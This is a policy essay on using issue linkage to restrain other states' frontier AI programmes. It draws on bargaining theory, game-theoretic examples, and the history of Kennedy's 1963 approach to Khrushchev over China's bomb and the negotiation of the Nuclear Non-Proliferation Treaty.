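# Using linked security issues to restrain other states' frontier AI development

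## What issue linkage is and how it could restrain another state's AI work

Issue linkage is a bargaining practice in which a state makes its conduct on one issue depend on another party's conduct on a separate, possibly unrelated, issue. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, and in return the United States withdrew missiles from Turkey and pledged not to invade Cuba. In 1911 Germany recognised a French protectorate in Morocco in exchange for French territory in the Congo. The Clinton administration tried in 1993–94 to make China's ordinary trading terms with the United States ("most favoured nation" status) conditional on better human rights, but failed. *A Plum for a Peach?*, a study of China's policy towards North Korea's nuclear weapons, cites all three episodes as evidence about great powers in general. Great powers can seldom force a linkage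 on one another, because the gap in strength between them is narrow and giving way damages their standing. The linkages that succeed between them are mostly exchanges.

Governments have often wanted to use issue linkage to restrain other countries' weapons programmes. A state that wants a foreign government to stop enriching uranium may have little to offer on the nuclear issue but much to offer on others, such as a disputed territory, a trade restriction or a missile-defence site. The same could be true of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building them. Ordinary arms control, in which each side accepts the same limit on the same weapon, suits AI badly. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree on this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, and two of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe,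 explain that civilian and military uses of AI are so intertwined, and often so alike in function, that inspectors could not check a limit without prying into a state's military and economic secrets. Linking AI to another issue may give a government a reason to accept a limit, but it does not solve the inspection problem.

### The parties and the kinds of linkage

The fullest version of issue linkage involves three governments. The *asking state* wants a programme restrained and makes offers or threats to achieve this. The *target state* runs the programme. The asking state may lack useful leverage over the target state, so it turns to an *intermediary*, usually the target state's ally, patron or supplier. For example, the United States has long asked China to press North Korea, and *A Plum for a Peach?* argues that China's willingness to do so has varied with American conduct over Taiwan.

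The intermediary, as the ally's patron, may well dislike the programme too. An ally's bomb can provoke a preventive strike, start a regional arms race, prompt rivals to build missile defences that weaken the patron's own deterrent, or embolden the ally to start crises that draw the patron in. But because a rival wants the programme stopped, the patron has a reason to hold out for concessions, even if it would gain a little from acting without them.

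In a two-party bargain, the intermediary is also the target, so the asking state is trying to get a rival to restrain itself. The rival will probably want more in return than an intermediary would for restraining an ally, because a government that pressures an ally risks some influence over that ally, while a government that restrains itself gives up the capability. Two rivals can also agree to keep a capability from other states, each restraining its own side, while still competing with each other. Scholars of nuclear diplomacy call this collusion.

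In *affirmative linkage*, a patron restrains its client's AI programme in exchange for a rival's concession on another issue. The concession is often an *assurance*, meaning words and acts that convince the patron that nobody will attack or erode its vital interest. A patron that thinks this interest is in danger will want public statements or changes of policy, while one that feels fairly safe may accept the rival's staying out of the way. In *retaliatory linkage*, the patron withholds restraint, or protects the client, to punish the rival's conduct on another issue. A patron that finds the rival's behaviour worrying may stop objecting to the client's programme, hoping to bring the rival back to the exchange. A patron that has concluded that the rival is hostile may shield the client openly, for instance by blocking sanctions.

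### What an outside government could cut off

Building a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, or *compute*, which comes mainly from advanced chips in large data centres. It also takes electricity to run the chips and engineers who know how to train very large models. Developers sometimes send a rival's model large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation.

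Chips give an outside government its strongest leverage. They are physical goods, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and the governments of the countries where those companies work can refuse export licences for the chips or for the machines that make them. Refusing licences mostly limits growth, though, because chips already delivered keep running, and a government that expects a cut-off can stockpile. A developer can also rent compute in foreign data centres without importing chips, so the countries that host those data centres are possible intermediaries, as are the countries that supply chip-making equipment.

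The other two inputs are harder to withhold. A government can refuse visas to foreign engineers or forbid its own engineers to work for a foreign laboratory, but it cannot take back knowledge that engineers already have. Companies sell model outputs to their customers and cannot easily tell which customers are collecting them to train models.

Vaynman and Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, whose infrastructure is observable and specialised. Chips and data centres also serve banks, hospitals and film studios, so cutting off access to them hurts the target state's wider economy. This makes a cut-off a stronger threat than an embargo on centrifuge parts, but also a more expensive one to carry out, because the supplier's own companies lose sales. A government that has already restricted chips can also offer to loosen the restriction in exchange for limits on something else.

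### Why linking can produce a deal

A government has no reason to accept an agreement on a single issue if it would make all the concessions. If the two sides add an issue on which the other government would make the concessions, each can give up what it values less in return for what it values more. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, took this idea from the economics of exchange. They offered a rationale for linkage based on mutual interest, in which governments that trade across issues can complete more bargains that benefit both sides. Most of the publicized linkage proposals of the 1970s, however, looked to them like attempts by countries with a strong position on one issue to gain leverage on others.

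Adding an issue can also do harm. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, analyzed the zone of possible agreement, the range of terms that every party prefers to having no deal. An added issue can create or widen this zone, but it can also shrink or destroy it, or benefit one side at the other's expense. Extra issues also bring unforeseen complications. For example, two governments might be able to settle a chip-licensing dispute on commercial terms, but fail because one of them insists on attaching a territorial claim. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that both of these founding works also stress the added burden of negotiating a bigger package.

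Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) uses games with two players and two choices each to distinguish forms of linkage. Mutual linkage applies when the players, choosing separately, reach an outcome that both find worse than an available alternative. Threat-induced linkage is close to blackmail, and Stein treats coerced linkage as distinct from both. Sebenius objected that such games allow only two parties with two options each. This is a serious limit here because a third government usually runs the AI programme.

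An exchange of this kind works only if the two sides rank the issues differently, so that each can give way on the one it finds less pressing. Their concessions must also be of comparable weight. *A Plum for a Peach?* treats both as requirements for a patron's bargain with a rival, and they may be hard to meet when the issue is AI. If two governments both believe that frontier AI will permanently decide their relative power, neither will find a concession on another issue large enough to trade for it.

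### An illustration in numbers

In this illustrative example, the intermediary loses 4 in each round (perhaps a year) by restraining the target state, and the asking state gains 7. The asking state loses 3 by giving the intermediary an assurance about, say, a disputed territory, and the intermediary gains 6. Neither government will act alone, because each would take a loss and get nothing in return. If they link the two issues, the asking state comes out 4 ahead (7 minus 3) and the intermediary 2 ahead (6 minus 4).

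| | Asking state gives the assurance | Asking state withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Intermediary restrains the target state** | asking state +4, intermediary +2 | asking state +7, intermediary −4 |
| **Intermediary does nothing** | asking state −3, intermediary +6 | 0 for both |

Both governments do better with the linked deal than with no deal, but they face a prisoner's dilemma, because in any single round each does better still by taking what the other gives and giving nothing back. If they expected to deal only once, and could not act at the same time and in view of each other, both would give nothing. A missile swap can be finished within months while each side watches, but a government has to keep restraining its AI programme.

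Repeating the exchange can give both governments a reason to keep the deal. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a government puts on a gain one round from now, compared with the same gain today. It is low when leaders are impatient or doubt that the arrangement will survive the next election or crisis. An intermediary that always keeps its side gets 2 per round, a discounted total of 2/(1−δ). If it takes the assurance and does nothing, it gets 6 once, after which the asking state withdraws and both get nothing. The intermediary does at least as well by keeping the deal if 2/(1−δ) ≥ 6, or δ ≥ 2/3. For the asking state, the condition is 4/(1−δ) ≥ 7, or δ ≥ 3/7 (about 0.43). The intermediary is therefore more likely than the asking state to break this deal.

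All of this assumes that the asking state notices cheating at once. Suppose instead that it notices with probability q in each round. An intermediary that cheats every round then gets 6 per round up to and including the round in which it is caught, which is worth 6/(1−δ(1−q)). Honesty is worth 2/(1−δ), which is at least as much when q ≥ 2(1−δ)/δ. With δ at 0.9, a 22 per cent chance of noticing in each round is enough. With δ at 0.7 the chance has to be 86 per cent, and below two-thirds no inspection is good enough. Linkage can therefore work with poor monitoring if the governments expect to deal with each other for decades, but not if the intermediary expects the relationship to break down soon.

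McGinnis's *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation* (1986) proves that players in several repeated prisoner's dilemmas at once can cooperate in games where cooperation would be irrational if they were played separately, because a player who cheats in one game can be punished in another. *Linkage Politics* extends the analysis to cases where third parties do some of the punishing.

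*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* attributes the extra strength that linkage provides to slack. When the parties have more than enough reason to cooperate on one issue, linkage lets the surplus support cooperation on another. The effect grows when the two benefits can partly replace each other, because losing both at once then hurts more than the sum of the separate losses. When the benefits reinforce each other, the result reverses, and governments may do better to keep the issues apart.

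### Promises, threats and what makes them believable

The asking state could try a threat. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if an opponent acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if the opponent complies. The asking state bears the burden of fulfilling a promise if it works, but of carrying out a threat if it fails.

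With the same figures, the asking state could instead threaten a measure, perhaps a trade embargo, that would set the intermediary back 6 and itself 5. The intermediary would lose 4 by giving way, so it will do so only if it thinks the chance of the threat being carried out is above two-thirds, since 6 times two-thirds is 4. If the threat works, the asking state gets its 7 without giving anything in return, which is better than the 4 it would net by offering an assurance. If the threat fails, the asking state must choose between doing nothing and losing 5 on a punishment that comes too late to change the decision. It would rather do nothing, and the intermediary can work that out in advance.

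The threat is therefore not *credible*, meaning that the asking state would not find it worthwhile to carry out when the time came. Making it hurt the intermediary more would not change this, because the asking state is deterred by its own cost of 5. Slantchev rejects the common idea that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the party carrying it out.

Slantchev groups the remedies under reducing one's own freedom of action, changing future payoffs, and manipulating risk, and illustrates the first with a crisis game. If both players escalate, each loses 5; if only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. In the equilibrium that Slantchev finds most plausible, a player who can still back down loses 0.2 on average. A player who has visibly and irreversibly given up that option gains 1, because the opponent then gives way. A leader can get part of this effect by handing the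 decision to someone less tempted to relent, such as a hawkish legislature, but a foreign government may doubt that the leader is really bound. Fully automating the punishment is believable but dangerous, because a false alarm would trigger it.

Even certain punishment will not move a government that expects to be punished whether or not it complies. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that coercion requires the target to believe both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will bring restraint. In the illustration, if the intermediary thinks there is a one-in-five chance of the embargo even after it complies, giving way makes sense only if the chance of an embargo after defiance exceeds 87 per cent. If it puts the chance of an embargo after compliance at one in three or more, no threat of this size can work. A government that fears a general campaign to hold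 back its technology may well expect chip controls even if it complies.

*Deterrence* uses threats to prevent an act not yet taken, and *compellence* uses them to make someone act or stop acting. Slantchev accepts that promises can serve either purpose but concludes that in practice threats work best for deterrence and promises for compellence. This is because a deterrent threat can stay in place indefinitely, leaving the opponent to take the dangerous step, while a compellent demand needs a deadline, or the opponent stalls. Slantchev's example is Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, who declared that he would wait until hell froze over for a Soviet answer about the missiles in Cuba. Had Washington waited, the missiles would have become operational. Compellent promises have a further advantage for AI, because a government that expects a reward has a reason to come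 forward with proof of its good behaviour, though the proof must still be hard to fake.

Demands about frontier AI are mostly compellence, because the work is already under way in the states that matter most. A threat against a future step, such as a bid for dominance, would count as deterrence. One example is the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals answer such a bid with preventive sabotage. Deterrent threats are vulnerable to what Slantchev calls salami tactics, in which the opponent advances in steps too small to justify the punishment. AI development is open to these tactics because models improve by increments, and no single training run need look like the forbidden act. Stein also discusses threats that cannot be reversed once carried out, such as killing hostages. Sabotage is also irreversible, whereas an export ban can be lifted the day after the target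 complies.

Most real efforts mix inducements and penalties. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, modelled the mix for the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with each potential proliferator in an arms race against a local rival. A state joins if the reward for joining plus the sanction for refusing is at least as large as its stake in the rivalry minus what the bomb would cost to build. A uniform treaty with small incentives is enough for states with little at stake, while states in the middle need tailored deals, such as a security guarantee. For states with the most at stake, the nuclear powers do best to impose sanctions instead of offering rewards. Verdier favours the nuclear powers by assuming that they act as one player and that other states believe their threats and promises. The model is hard to apply to frontier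 AI because the states with the most advanced programmes probably have the most at stake and are also the least likely to yield to sanctions.

### The record in practice

The best statistical evidence comes from alliance treaties. Earlier studies looked mainly at agreements that governments had reached, so nobody could tell whether linkage had helped. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) added failed negotiations and compared similar talks with and without an offer of trade cooperation. Between 1860 and 1945, such offers substantially raised the chance of an alliance. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimates the increase at 36 percentage points. It also finds that vulnerable buffer states, located between two rivals that had recently been at war, were invaded less often when their alliances included trade provisions.

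In *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, Poast (2013) estimates that linkage offers raised the chance of agreement by at most 23 percentage points, after allowing for offers that historians may have failed to record. For 1815–1859, trade offers seem to have lowered the chance of agreement, though the sample is small. Poast attributes this to the low value that governments then put on free trade. Over the whole period, 20 of 308 European alliance negotiations involved an economic offer of any kind. Governments evidently find linkage expensive or awkward, and those that try it may differ from those that don't in ways that matching cannot account for. Poast argues that if linkage works when survival is at stake, it should work elsewhere. That may be true among would-be allies, but rivals bargaining over a technology that each might use against the other have much less shared interest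 to begin with.

Domestic politics partly explains why linkage is rare. *Linkage Diplomacy* (Davis 2008) traces the Anglo-Japanese alliance from 1902 to 1923. Britain gave Japan favourable economic treatment to strengthen the alliance, but competition between the two economies made lopsided concessions hard to grant. In tariff talks, where business interests had more say, the British used the alliance as leverage to demand reciprocity. With AI chips, business pressure can instead favour concessions, because chip companies want to sell. Opposition is more likely to come from legislators and officials who worry about security.

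*Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) examines how President Nixon, who clearly had the stronger bargaining position, got Japan to limit its textile exports. Between 1969 and 1972 he linked the limits to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the war. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to the American textile industry, and Washington had similar leverage over them, but Nixon refused to link trade and security in those cases. In Musgrave's model, a president who faces one issue blocked by Congress and another blocked by a foreign government can break both deadlocks with a package that gives each opponent something. Musgrave suspects that a president's freedom may matter most for keeping issues separate. A state that asks an intermediary to link two issues may first have to deal with a leader who can refuse to discuss them together.

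### Four questions for any linkage

**What is each part of the bargain worth to each side?** Outsiders cannot assign exact values such as 4 or 7 in a real case, but they can look at which issue each government raises first, what it has given up for similar things before, and who at home would lose from the deal. They also need to ask whether the intermediary would have restrained the target state without getting anything in return, in which case the asking state gains nothing from its concession.

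**How much influence does the intermediary have over the target state?** If pressure stops the programme only some of the time, it must work at least three times in seven for the asking state to break even on the illustrative figures. The intermediary receives its 6 whether or not the pressure works, which gives it a reason to pretend to try. Dependence does not guarantee influence either, because a patron that fears its client's collapse, as China fears North Korea's, may not dare to withdraw the aid that sustains the client. In the two-party form, the question is whether the government can control its own companies.

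The asking state has to judge both whether the intermediary is pressing the target state and whether the target's AI programme has slowed. If the programme continues, the intermediary may have broken its promise, or it may have pressed the target and been refused, and the two cases call for different responses. Oil deliveries and chip shipments leave records, but a private warning to an ambassador leaves little evidence, and training a model in a data centre that also does ordinary commercial work may leave little as well.

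**Will the bargain last?** *A Plum for a Peach?* identifies two ways such exchanges can fail: one side's gain shrinks and nothing of similar weight replaces it, or the wider relationship turns hostile and other priorities crowd out restraint. In the illustration, the intermediary gives up 4 to gain 6, so it needs a discount factor of at least 4/6, or about 0.67. If the value of the assurance falls from 6 to 5, the threshold rises to 0.8. Restraint also means giving up more each year as frontier AI becomes more capable. A deal that began as an exchange of 4 for 6 could become 6 for 6 within a few years, even if neither side cheated.

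## Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev over the Chinese bomb, 1963

In 1963 the United States tried to get the Soviet Union to stop China's nuclear weapons programme, or at least to stand aside while the United States stopped it. Moscow looked like the right intermediary because it was China's treaty ally and had given early help to the programme, which Mao Zedong authorised in January 1955. By 1963 the Soviet and Chinese governments were quarrelling openly, partly over how far to risk nuclear war with the West. American officials hoped that the quarrel would make Soviet leaders willing to act, and that Moscow still had enough influence in Beijing to make a difference.

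In January 1963 President Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of a nuclear test ban, which his government was negotiating with Moscow, was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000), which reconstructs the episode from declassified files, reports that Kennedy expected China to be the main American antagonist from the late 1960s on. The day after the council met, the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman wrote to him that, because Soviet leaders dreaded a nuclear-armed West Germany, the two powers might reach an understanding that covered both Germany and China. Harriman thought that together they could compel China to stop, and could threaten to destroy its facilities if necessary.

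Kennedy and several of his officials had raised China with Soviet leaders before 1963, but the Soviets showed no sign of concern (Wang 2020, *The Monolith Cracking*). When Kennedy tried again in January 1963, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov replied that Moscow could not speak for other socialist countries.

### The multilateral force as a bargaining chip

The German half of Harriman's plan conflicted with another American plan, the *multilateral force* (MLF). West Germany and other non-nuclear European allies disliked the United States having sole control of the nuclear weapons in Europe. To address this, the United States proposed a fleet armed with medium-range ballistic missiles under NATO's control, with the non-nuclear allies sharing in decisions about their use. American officials argued that the MLF would tie West Germany more closely to the alliance and so weaken any wish for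 its own bomb. Moscow feared that it would put nuclear weapons within West Germany's reach. In April 1963 the Soviet government warned in a diplomatic note that it would draw its own conclusions if the West spread nuclear arms in this way, which American analysts read as a threat to share nuclear weapons inside the communist bloc.

On 17 May McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and proposed a private exchange of views on China's programme. Dobrynin turned the conversation to the MLF, which he said did not make it easier for his government to deal with Chinese nuclear ambitions, and would not discuss China any further. He had come close to making a concession on the MLF a condition for cooperation on China, and at least one American official took up the idea. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon aide, drafted a paper on "aborting"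 the Chinese capability through joint steps ranging from political persuasion, led by Moscow, to air strikes on a few Chinese installations. Barber believed that Moscow would never support any of this unless Washington dropped or substantially changed the MLF.

The best-known evidence that Kennedy agreed comes from William Foster, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In an August 1964 interview, which the government kept secret until 1994, Foster said that Kennedy had been willing to sacrifice the MLF to get Soviet cooperation "in taking action, if necessary physically, against China". He also recalled Kennedy musing aloud that an anonymous aeroplane, American or Soviet, might take out the Chinese facilities.

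Foster was speaking from memory, nine months after Kennedy's death, but the record from 1963 supports part of his account. At a cabinet meeting a few weeks before Harriman left for Moscow, Foster mentioned cooperation with the Soviets against the Chinese programme, and Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the MLF. Bundy called it a bargaining point. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected that the allies were too deeply involved, and Kennedy let the matter drop. But Kennedy was talking about giving up the MLF as part of an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Foster's later account goes further by describing the MLF as something to give up in exchange for physical action against China.

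### Harriman in Moscow

Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban, and the agenda left little room for a trade. In London on 12 July, according to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1963), he and the British agreed to seek a test ban that was not tied to the non-aggression pact Moscow wanted between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The ban would come first, and "non-dissemination", an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons, second.

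The first meeting with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, in the Kremlin on 15 July lasted more than three hours. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* (1963) gives a full account. Khrushchev wanted the non-aggression pact, a freeze on military budgets, inspection posts to prevent surprise attacks, and an end to American trade discrimination. Harriman linked none of these requests to China. When he first asked about the Chinese, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Beijing if he could get a visa.

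Near the end, Harriman tried again to exchange views on what would happen when China exploded its bomb, though he did not expect to settle the problem. Khrushchev saw no use in discussing what might happen. He said that exploding a bomb was different from producing weapons, and that the balance of forces would not change because only the United States and the Soviet Union had so far been able to afford a stockpile. Fifteen people from three governments were in the room, and a communist leader was very unlikely to discuss measures against an ally in front of them.

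In a message dated the same day, Kennedy told Harriman to stress that even small Chinese nuclear forces could be very dangerous to everyone. Harriman was to find out how Khrushchev thought the Chinese programme could be limited or prevented, and whether he was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action". Burr and Richelson do not mention any concession Harriman could offer in return.

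Three days later Harriman decided to say less about non-dissemination. In a *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* of 18 July, he explained that the Soviets had brushed the subject off several times and that, if he pursued it, they would probably bring up the MLF, which would force him to retreat. He had pressed them on China whenever he could, without result. He was thus steering away from the one subject on which his government had something that Moscow badly wanted.

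Harriman saw Khrushchev again on 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Khrushchev now argued that a nuclear-armed China would be more restrained, since the countries without nuclear weapons shouted loudest. He rejected the idea that China could threaten the Soviet Union, and he would not agree to isolate Beijing while France, an American ally, held out against the test ban.

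The treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, put some pressure on China. Harriman told Khrushchev that no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere, so China would have had to give up its pursuit of the bomb if it signed. China refused to sign. In October 1963 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, conceded to Kennedy that an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons would make China's political position more difficult, but Moscow went no further in Kennedy's lifetime.

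### The approach of 1964 and the Chinese test

Lyndon Johnson inherited the problem in November 1963, when opinion in Washington was already shifting. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had written a long series of studies concluding that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia. By spring 1964 he also argued that the United States could not be sure of finding every facility, and that China could rebuild whatever it lost.

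In late summer 1964 American intelligence concluded that a Chinese test was close. Rusk, Bundy, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and the CIA director John McCone discussed it over lunch on 15 September. *Memorandum of Discussion at Luncheon* (McCone, 1964) records Rusk saying that precise intelligence about the date would make no difference to him, because he knew the test was inevitable and knew of no political action he would take. McCone disagreed, saying that with firm information Rusk might contact Gromyko or Dobrynin, or the president might write privately to Khrushchev.

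The same men then met the president. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reproduces Bundy's memorandum of that day. The advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack but saw several possibilities for joint action with the Soviet government. There is no record that Rusk raised these possibilities with Dobrynin. Bundy met the ambassador at the end of September and found that Moscow was not interested in cooperating against the Chinese programme. With an election weeks away, the administration wanted to avoid a confrontation.

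China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, the same week that Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. The device used enriched uranium, but the Americans had expected plutonium. They had mistaken a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor and judged the enrichment plant at Lanzhou too small to make weapons-grade material. In fact, in mid-1963 Lanzhou was only months away from producing enough for a bomb. When Kennedy discussed a commando raid with a visiting Taiwanese general in September 1963, he mentioned Baotou as the target. Even with full Soviet consent, an attack might therefore have left out Lanzhou, the most important plant.

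### What Kennedy meant by "action"

Historians disagree about what Kennedy was asking Khrushchev to do. Gordon Chang, who in 1988 was the first to document that the administration had considered force, reads "action" as joint political measures and, if those failed, military ones. Burr and Richelson agree, and their documents add a good deal to the case. The evidence includes Barber's paper, Harriman's letter of January 1963, and an entry in the diary of Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, about a White House meeting on 21 June. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) prints a line from that entry that the official published version left out, in which Foster told the meeting that if the United States could get together with the Soviets, the Chinese "could be handled even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities".

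Lawrence Freedman takes the opposite view, that Kennedy had no specific idea in mind and was not really pressing for a strike. Bundy wrote much the same in *Danger and Survival*, calling the discussions talk without serious planning or real intent. Some evidence supports this view too. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that using overt force against China was unrealistic and that retaliation was likely if the United States acted alone. In September Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry several hundred commandos to the Chinese plants without being shot down, and asked for plans that fitted the facts.

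Bundy's version is too mild. On 31 July 1963, days after Khrushchev's second refusal, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a contingency plan for a conventional attack on the Chinese facilities, which officials who only wanted to talk would not have needed. The Chiefs delivered one in December. But the request came after Harriman's instructions, so Kennedy probably had no worked-out operation in mind when he wrote of "U.S. action." The strongest testimony that he wanted force also comes from Foster, who had suggested the accidental drop himself and may have remembered the president as agreeing with him more than he did.

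Whatever Kennedy privately intended, the American question was vague enough that Khrushchev could have taken it to mean anything from a joint note to joint bombing. In late June the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had suggested to Kennedy that they send the Chinese a joint note with the Russians, while Barber's paper ended with joint bombing. The consequences of agreeing would have been very different in each case.

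### Why Moscow refused

Moscow had already used up most of its influence over the Chinese programme. Beijing complained in August 1963 that the Soviets had torn up an agreement on military technology in June 1959 and refused to hand over a sample atomic bomb. The Soviets withdrew their specialists from China in 1960. Hughes (1963) judged in a State Department intelligence memorandum, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, that Moscow had done almost everything in its power to impede the programme, short of drastic measures. It could still cut off petroleum and other deliveries, but trade had shrunk so far that a boycott would have hurt China little. Moscow was thus an intermediary that would have acted anyway, since it had supplied much of the restraint Washington wanted before Washington offered anything for it. Wang argues that the administration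 wanted to exploit the split without deepening it, because it hoped to use what leverage Moscow had left. But the split had removed most of that leverage, even as it made Moscow a possible partner.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Kennedy had also asked whether Moscow would accept American action. The Joint Chiefs thought that Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and quick Chinese acquiescence, and Khrushchev could have cooperated by standing aside, even if he had no influence in Beijing.

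Khrushchev held back partly because being seen to side with the Americans would hurt him politically. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow, possibly because Harriman was there, and some Soviet leaders were unhappy about the quarrel. The Chinese government was soon accusing Moscow of ganging up with "imperialist bandits". Khrushchev joked to Harriman that support from a capitalist could get him expelled from the party. His negotiators wanted as many countries as possible to sign the test ban, to isolate China, but as Harriman reported in a later *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, they insisted on a withdrawal clause that would not look like direct Soviet pressure on Beijing. They were content to let poorer countries apply the pressure. So Moscow was willing to work against China, but not openly and alongside Washington.

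Khrushchev's low estimate of the danger is harder to judge, because he would have said the same things if he only wanted to avoid the subject. But he had told an American official in 1959 that one bomb does not make a great power, so he did not invent the argument for Harriman. Kennedy's own planners held a similar view. Two weeks before the Kremlin meeting, Walt Rostow, the head of the State Department's planning staff, wrote to Harriman that nobody would believe a small Chinese force could serve as an umbrella for aggression. Hughes suspected that the Soviets were more worried than they let on, and noted that Khrushchev became evasive when asked whether China might turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. But Hughes also thought that Moscow believed a serious Chinese arsenal was years away and hoped that new leaders in Beijing would mend relations before then. On that view, a strike in 1963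 would have wrecked any chance of reconciliation to remove a threat that might never come.

Washington never offered to give up the Multilateral Force (MLF), a proposed NATO nuclear fleet, in exchange for Khrushchev's cooperation against the Chinese bomb. Harriman had no authority to make the trade, Rusk had blocked the idea at home, and nobody asked Khrushchev what he would do if the United States dropped the MLF. Khrushchev did suggest a different concession, that the United States leave Taiwan, recognise China's communist government and admit it to the United Nations before it had the bomb. But that would have rewarded China, and Washington did not take it up.

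The documents cannot show how Khrushchev would have answered a firm offer, but they suggest limits on what one could have achieved. Dropping the MLF would have met a real Soviet fear. It would not have restored Moscow's influence in Beijing, made open collusion safer for Khrushchev or made the Chinese threat more immediate, and it seems unlikely to have won Soviet consent to an attack on an ally. An agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons was a more realistic goal. Moscow had told Beijing that it was withholding the bomb from China to keep West Germany from getting one. Hughes pointed out that Moscow could not then accept special nuclear arrangements for West Germany without openly discriminating against China. He therefore expected the Soviets to insist, at least in any early round of talks, that an agreement rule out the MLF. Washington later abandoned the MLF on the way to the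 Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

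## How the superpowers held back their own allies, 1965–1990

The multilateral force (MLF), a proposed fleet that Moscow feared, would have given West Germany a share in decisions about nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing NATO's members to accept it at the end of 1964, and it was never created. Soviet and American negotiators then worked towards a treaty that would rule out anything like it. Governments began signing that treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in July 1968. Under it, the five states that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons, and every other member gave up the right to acquire any.

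Both superpowers were concerned above all with West Germany. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* recounts that preventing a West German bomb was a key concern for politicians and diplomats in both East and West. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that the treaty "is directed against the FRG [Federal Republic of Germany]". He thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but that a West German one would create a danger of world war. The historian Leopoldo Nuti quotes the remark, from research by Balazs Szalontai, in a set of reviews titled *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017).

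### What each government paid

To secure the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States gave up the Multilateral Force (MLF), a proposed NATO nuclear fleet, and lost some of Bonn's goodwill. By the mid-1960s, giving up the fleet was a smaller sacrifice than it had seemed in 1963, because few allies wanted it. The treaty also barred the United States from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone else, which it had little wish to do. In return, the Soviet Union made the same promise and helped press other governments to join.

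In return, Moscow dropped its objections to the American warheads already stationed in West Germany under American control. It also gave up the option of arming its own allies with nuclear weapons, an option that its experience with China had made unattractive. Each superpower therefore gave up something it had mostly stopped wanting, in exchange for the other's promise to do the same. I suspect the bargain held largely because it required so little of either side.

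The heaviest burden fell on West Germany. It had renounced the production of nuclear weapons in 1954, but the treaty would permanently close off every other route to them. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American background paper for Johnson's trip to Konrad Adenauer's funeral, attributed German reluctance to one unspoken consideration, which was that the Germans did not want to give up access to atomic military power permanently while Moscow still blocked reunification. In effect, Bonn linked its nuclear option to reunification, but nobody offered it reunification in return. The paper also noted that the Germans saw little benefit in the treaty and expected tremendous pressure to sign. Washington did soften the terms; the Wilson Center's summary of the paper notes that several West German suggestions went into the American draft.

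Bonn signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969 and completed ratification in May 1975, judging by the dates of the official statements reprinted in Kuentzel's *Bonn und die Bombe*. It gave way because it relied on American protection against the Soviet army. Moscow had no comparable leverage over Beijing in 1963. Hal Brands, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, wonders how much of the credit belongs to the American security guarantee and how much to the troops who backed it. For West Germany the two are hard to separate, since an American withdrawal would have ended both.

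The superpowers bribed and threatened some of their clients into signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 they began consulting each other routinely. Bidgood and Potter, in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, describe meetings of the main nuclear exporters at which Moscow regularly sided with the governments that wanted strict controls. Washington agreed with the Soviet Union more often than with France, West Germany or Japan, whose companies had reactors and fuel plants to sell.

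### The theory of collusion

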